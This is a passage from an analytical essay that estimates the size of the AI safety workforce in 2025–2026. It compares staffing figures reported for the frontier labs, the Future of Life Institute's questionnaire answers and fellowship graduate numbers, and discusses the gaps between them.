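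Labs come out as the smallest sector, which is hard to believe given other counts. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that the people who make sure AI is safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Its free opening mentions "a rough estimate" of staffing but gives no total. According to a summary on a news site, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 staff.

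If the summary is accurate, Olson found more than four times as many people as the 85 technical FTEs that McAleese attributed to the first three of those labs. Hiring in the six months between the two counts can't explain a difference that large. Mentat notes that "safety" is undefined in the count, so it could include people who handle abusive users or write policy as well as those who study how to control advanced AI.

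The number of safety staff at OpenAI depends heavily on how safety work is defined. McAleese put it at 15 technical FTEs, close to Kokotajlo's estimate that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence in August 2024. But during the 2026 court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter put the number at about 200, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He included the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, prepare for severe risks, train models to follow human values, write the rules for how models should behave, and investigate.

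Both numbers could be right. Someone who builds a filter to stop ChatGPT from helping with weapons would be among Kolter's 200 but perhaps not McAleese's 15. If that person moved to METR, they would count as joining the field under the narrow definition, but as moving from a lab to an independent organization under the broad one.

Updating the figures for only two sectors changes the results substantially. The right-hand column below replaces McAleese's numbers for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with the reported figure of 373, which also covers xAI. It also raises the UK AI Security Institute's technical staff from 50 to 100, a number the institute had passed by June 2026.

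| Sector | McAleese's technical FTEs | With newer figures for labs and AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 (15%) | 378 (40%) |
| Independent organizations | 332 (55%) | 332 (35%) |
| Universities | 131 (22%) | 131 (14%) |
| Government | 51 (8%) | 101 (11%) |
| Total | 604 | 942 |

The independent organizations' share falls from 55% to 35%, although their headcount is the same in both columns. The right-hand column isn't a proper estimate because it combines figures from 2025 and 2026 and uses at least two definitions of safety. Some independent organizations have grown since McAleese counted them, but they would have needed to more than double, to about 745 people, to keep a 55% share. If only half of Olson's 373 people do technical safety work in McAleese's sense, the labs' share is 25%. A labs' share between 25% and 40% seems more likely than 15%, but these sources don't support a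 much narrower range.

The reported 3.4% also needs care because its denominator includes everyone the labs employ. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) used the companies' hiring pages and found that in March 2026 research made up 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%. Adverts don't show how many people a company will hire, but sales teams were evidently growing fast.

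Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 50 of them on safety, and then hires another 1,000, of whom 30 work on safety. The safety team has grown by 60%, but its share of staff has dropped from 5% to 4%. It would be reasonable to criticize the lab's priorities over that drop, but it wouldn't mean that safety researchers were leaving.

### What the labs disclose

The labs could settle much of this by publishing their own figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has asked for them in a questionnaire it sends to AI companies, which it grades on safety. In the 2026 edition, it asked each company to describe any team focused mainly on technical safety research and to give the team's approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. It told companies to count each person once, under their main team, and to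 distinguish work on the safety of current products from longer-term research. A full set of answers would have been better than any outside estimate.

Five of the nine companies returned the questionnaire, and only one gave a number. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the answers to this question were:

| Company | Teams named | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
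| OpenAI | Several, under its heads of safety systems and alignment | None given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None given |
| Meta | One for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, another for AI security | None given |
| Google DeepMind | No answer published | None given |

Even Z.ai's number is of limited use, because the Chinese company describes the team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's restrictions. If only longer-term research counts as AI safety, the right number for Z.ai could be zero.

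OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including dangerous capability evaluations and work on anti-scheming, but not how many people worked on each. The size of its safety staff can't be a closely guarded secret, because Kolter gave a figure in public the same year. The lack of figures doesn't show that the teams are small, since a company may not want to give a critic a number to publish beside a competitor's.

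The questionnaire can't yet show change over time either, because only OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) responded in both summers. In 2025, xAI also responded, but Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). xAI didn't return the 2026 questionnaire, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. This is consistent with the two or three people Mentat mentions.

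### A larger estimate of the whole field

The only more recent figure for the whole field seems to come from a forum comment by Kidd, who described the field as "still very small (2-4k FTEs)". He did not explain how he reached that figure or whom it counts, and the comment has no clear date.

Kidd's range runs from almost twice McAleese's total to more than three and a half times it, so he treats the field's size as uncertain by a factor of two. The two estimates aren't entirely independent, since Kidd supplied some of McAleese's data. Kidd runs the largest fellowship and deals with employers across the field, so he may well know of people whom a search of staff pages would miss. He may also be using a broader definition.

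If the 50% to 100% undercount that readers suggested applied to all 1,100 of McAleese's FTEs, the total would be 1,650 to 2,200, which overlaps with the bottom of Kidd's range. Adding a year of growth would bring the two estimates closer. Both sources are therefore compatible with a field of about 2,000 people in 2026, but a field of 4,000 would mean that McAleese missed most of it or used a much narrower definition.

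Part of the difference could come from whether estimates count fellows. In spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people were projected to finish technical research fellowships that year. If each worked full-time for three months, they would contribute 500 to 625 FTEs over the year, about as many as McAleese estimates for the entire technical field. He gives MATS only 20 FTEs, so he can't have counted most of its fellows.

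### More graduates than the field seems to absorb

The same projection allows a test of the sources against one another. If 80% of those 2,000 to 2,500 fellows went on to work in AI safety, as MATS reports for its older alumni, then 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in 2026. McAleese's growth rates imply an increase of about 280 people a year:

604 × 21% + 500 × 30% ≈ 127 + 150 = 277

The fellowships appear to supply six or seven times as many people as the field gains. The mismatch may be larger, because the projection covers only technical research fellowships, and policy fellowships may produce several hundred more graduates a year. If the two groups don't overlap, the right comparison for the technical fellows is the 127 people added on the technical side.

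The projection is uncertain because it relied on research that hadn't yet appeared, but a modest error in it wouldn't remove a gap this large. Either at least one of the other figures is badly wrong, or the figures describe different things.

Repeat fellowships explain a little, since about a fifth of the fellows in Clay's dataset had done more than one programme. Removing a fifth of the 2026 graduates would leave 1,600 to 2,000 people, and 80% of those would be 1,280 to 1,600. Some fellows, including several on ARENA's courses, also had safety jobs lined up before they started, so the fellowships did not add them to the field.

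With McAleese's numbers, departures can't explain why the field grew by only 280 people if 1,600 joined. About 1,320 people would have had to leave, which is more than the 1,100 he counted in the whole field.

A lower placement rate is a much better explanation. The 80% figure comes mainly from MATS, which is highly selective. Part-time programmes such as SPAR probably place a smaller share of participants in safety jobs. But for this to explain the whole gap by itself, the average rate would have to be between 11% and 14%, which seems too low for programmes that often accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

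Growth has probably been faster than the fitted curves imply. Between McAleese's two estimates, the technical field doubled in three years and the non-technical field grew fivefold, or about 26% and 71% a year. At those rates, the field would gain about 510 people in the following year. That figure is generous because some of the growth comes from a longer list of organizations, but it is still less than a third of 1,600.

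The remaining explanation is undercounting, and two comparisons suggest that it is substantial. Independent researchers made up more than a third of the 2024 MATS survey's respondents who worked in the field, but McAleese's list consists almost entirely of organizations. If new fellows divided in the same way, he would have counted only about 1,000 to 1,260 of the 1,600 to 2,000 joiners.

The other comparison uses Clay's profiles, which date from about the same time as McAleese's estimate. Even if the alumni Clay missed were only half as likely to be in the field as those he found, his nine programmes would account for about 780 to 1,035 people. That would leave only about 65 to 320 of McAleese's 1,100 for professors, civil servants, senior lab staff and others who never did one of those fellowships. Clay's rough coding may make his figure too high, but the error would have to be large for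 McAleese's total to be about right.

Several moderate corrections together can bring the numbers into line. Suppose the field has 3,000 people, the middle of Kidd's range, and grows by 25% a year while 10% of its members leave. It would then take in 750 people to grow and 300 to replace those who left, or 1,050 in all. On the other side, suppose 2,250 people finish fellowships, 250 go on to another one and half of the remaining 2,000 find work in the field. That makes 1,000 newcomers. (Apart from the size of the field and the number of fellows, these inputs are invented.)

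Those totals nearly match, but they leave only 50 places for people who haven't done a fellowship, and labs and governments certainly hire more than that from elsewhere. The average placement rate is therefore probably below 50%, unless the field is growing faster than 25% a year. For the rate to be 80%, a field of 3,000 with the same exits would have to grow by at least 40% in 2026, even if it hired only former fellows. Such growth is possible at the labs, some of which have expanded their research staff much faster, but it is harder to reconcile with the shortage of supervisors that employers described to Teichman.
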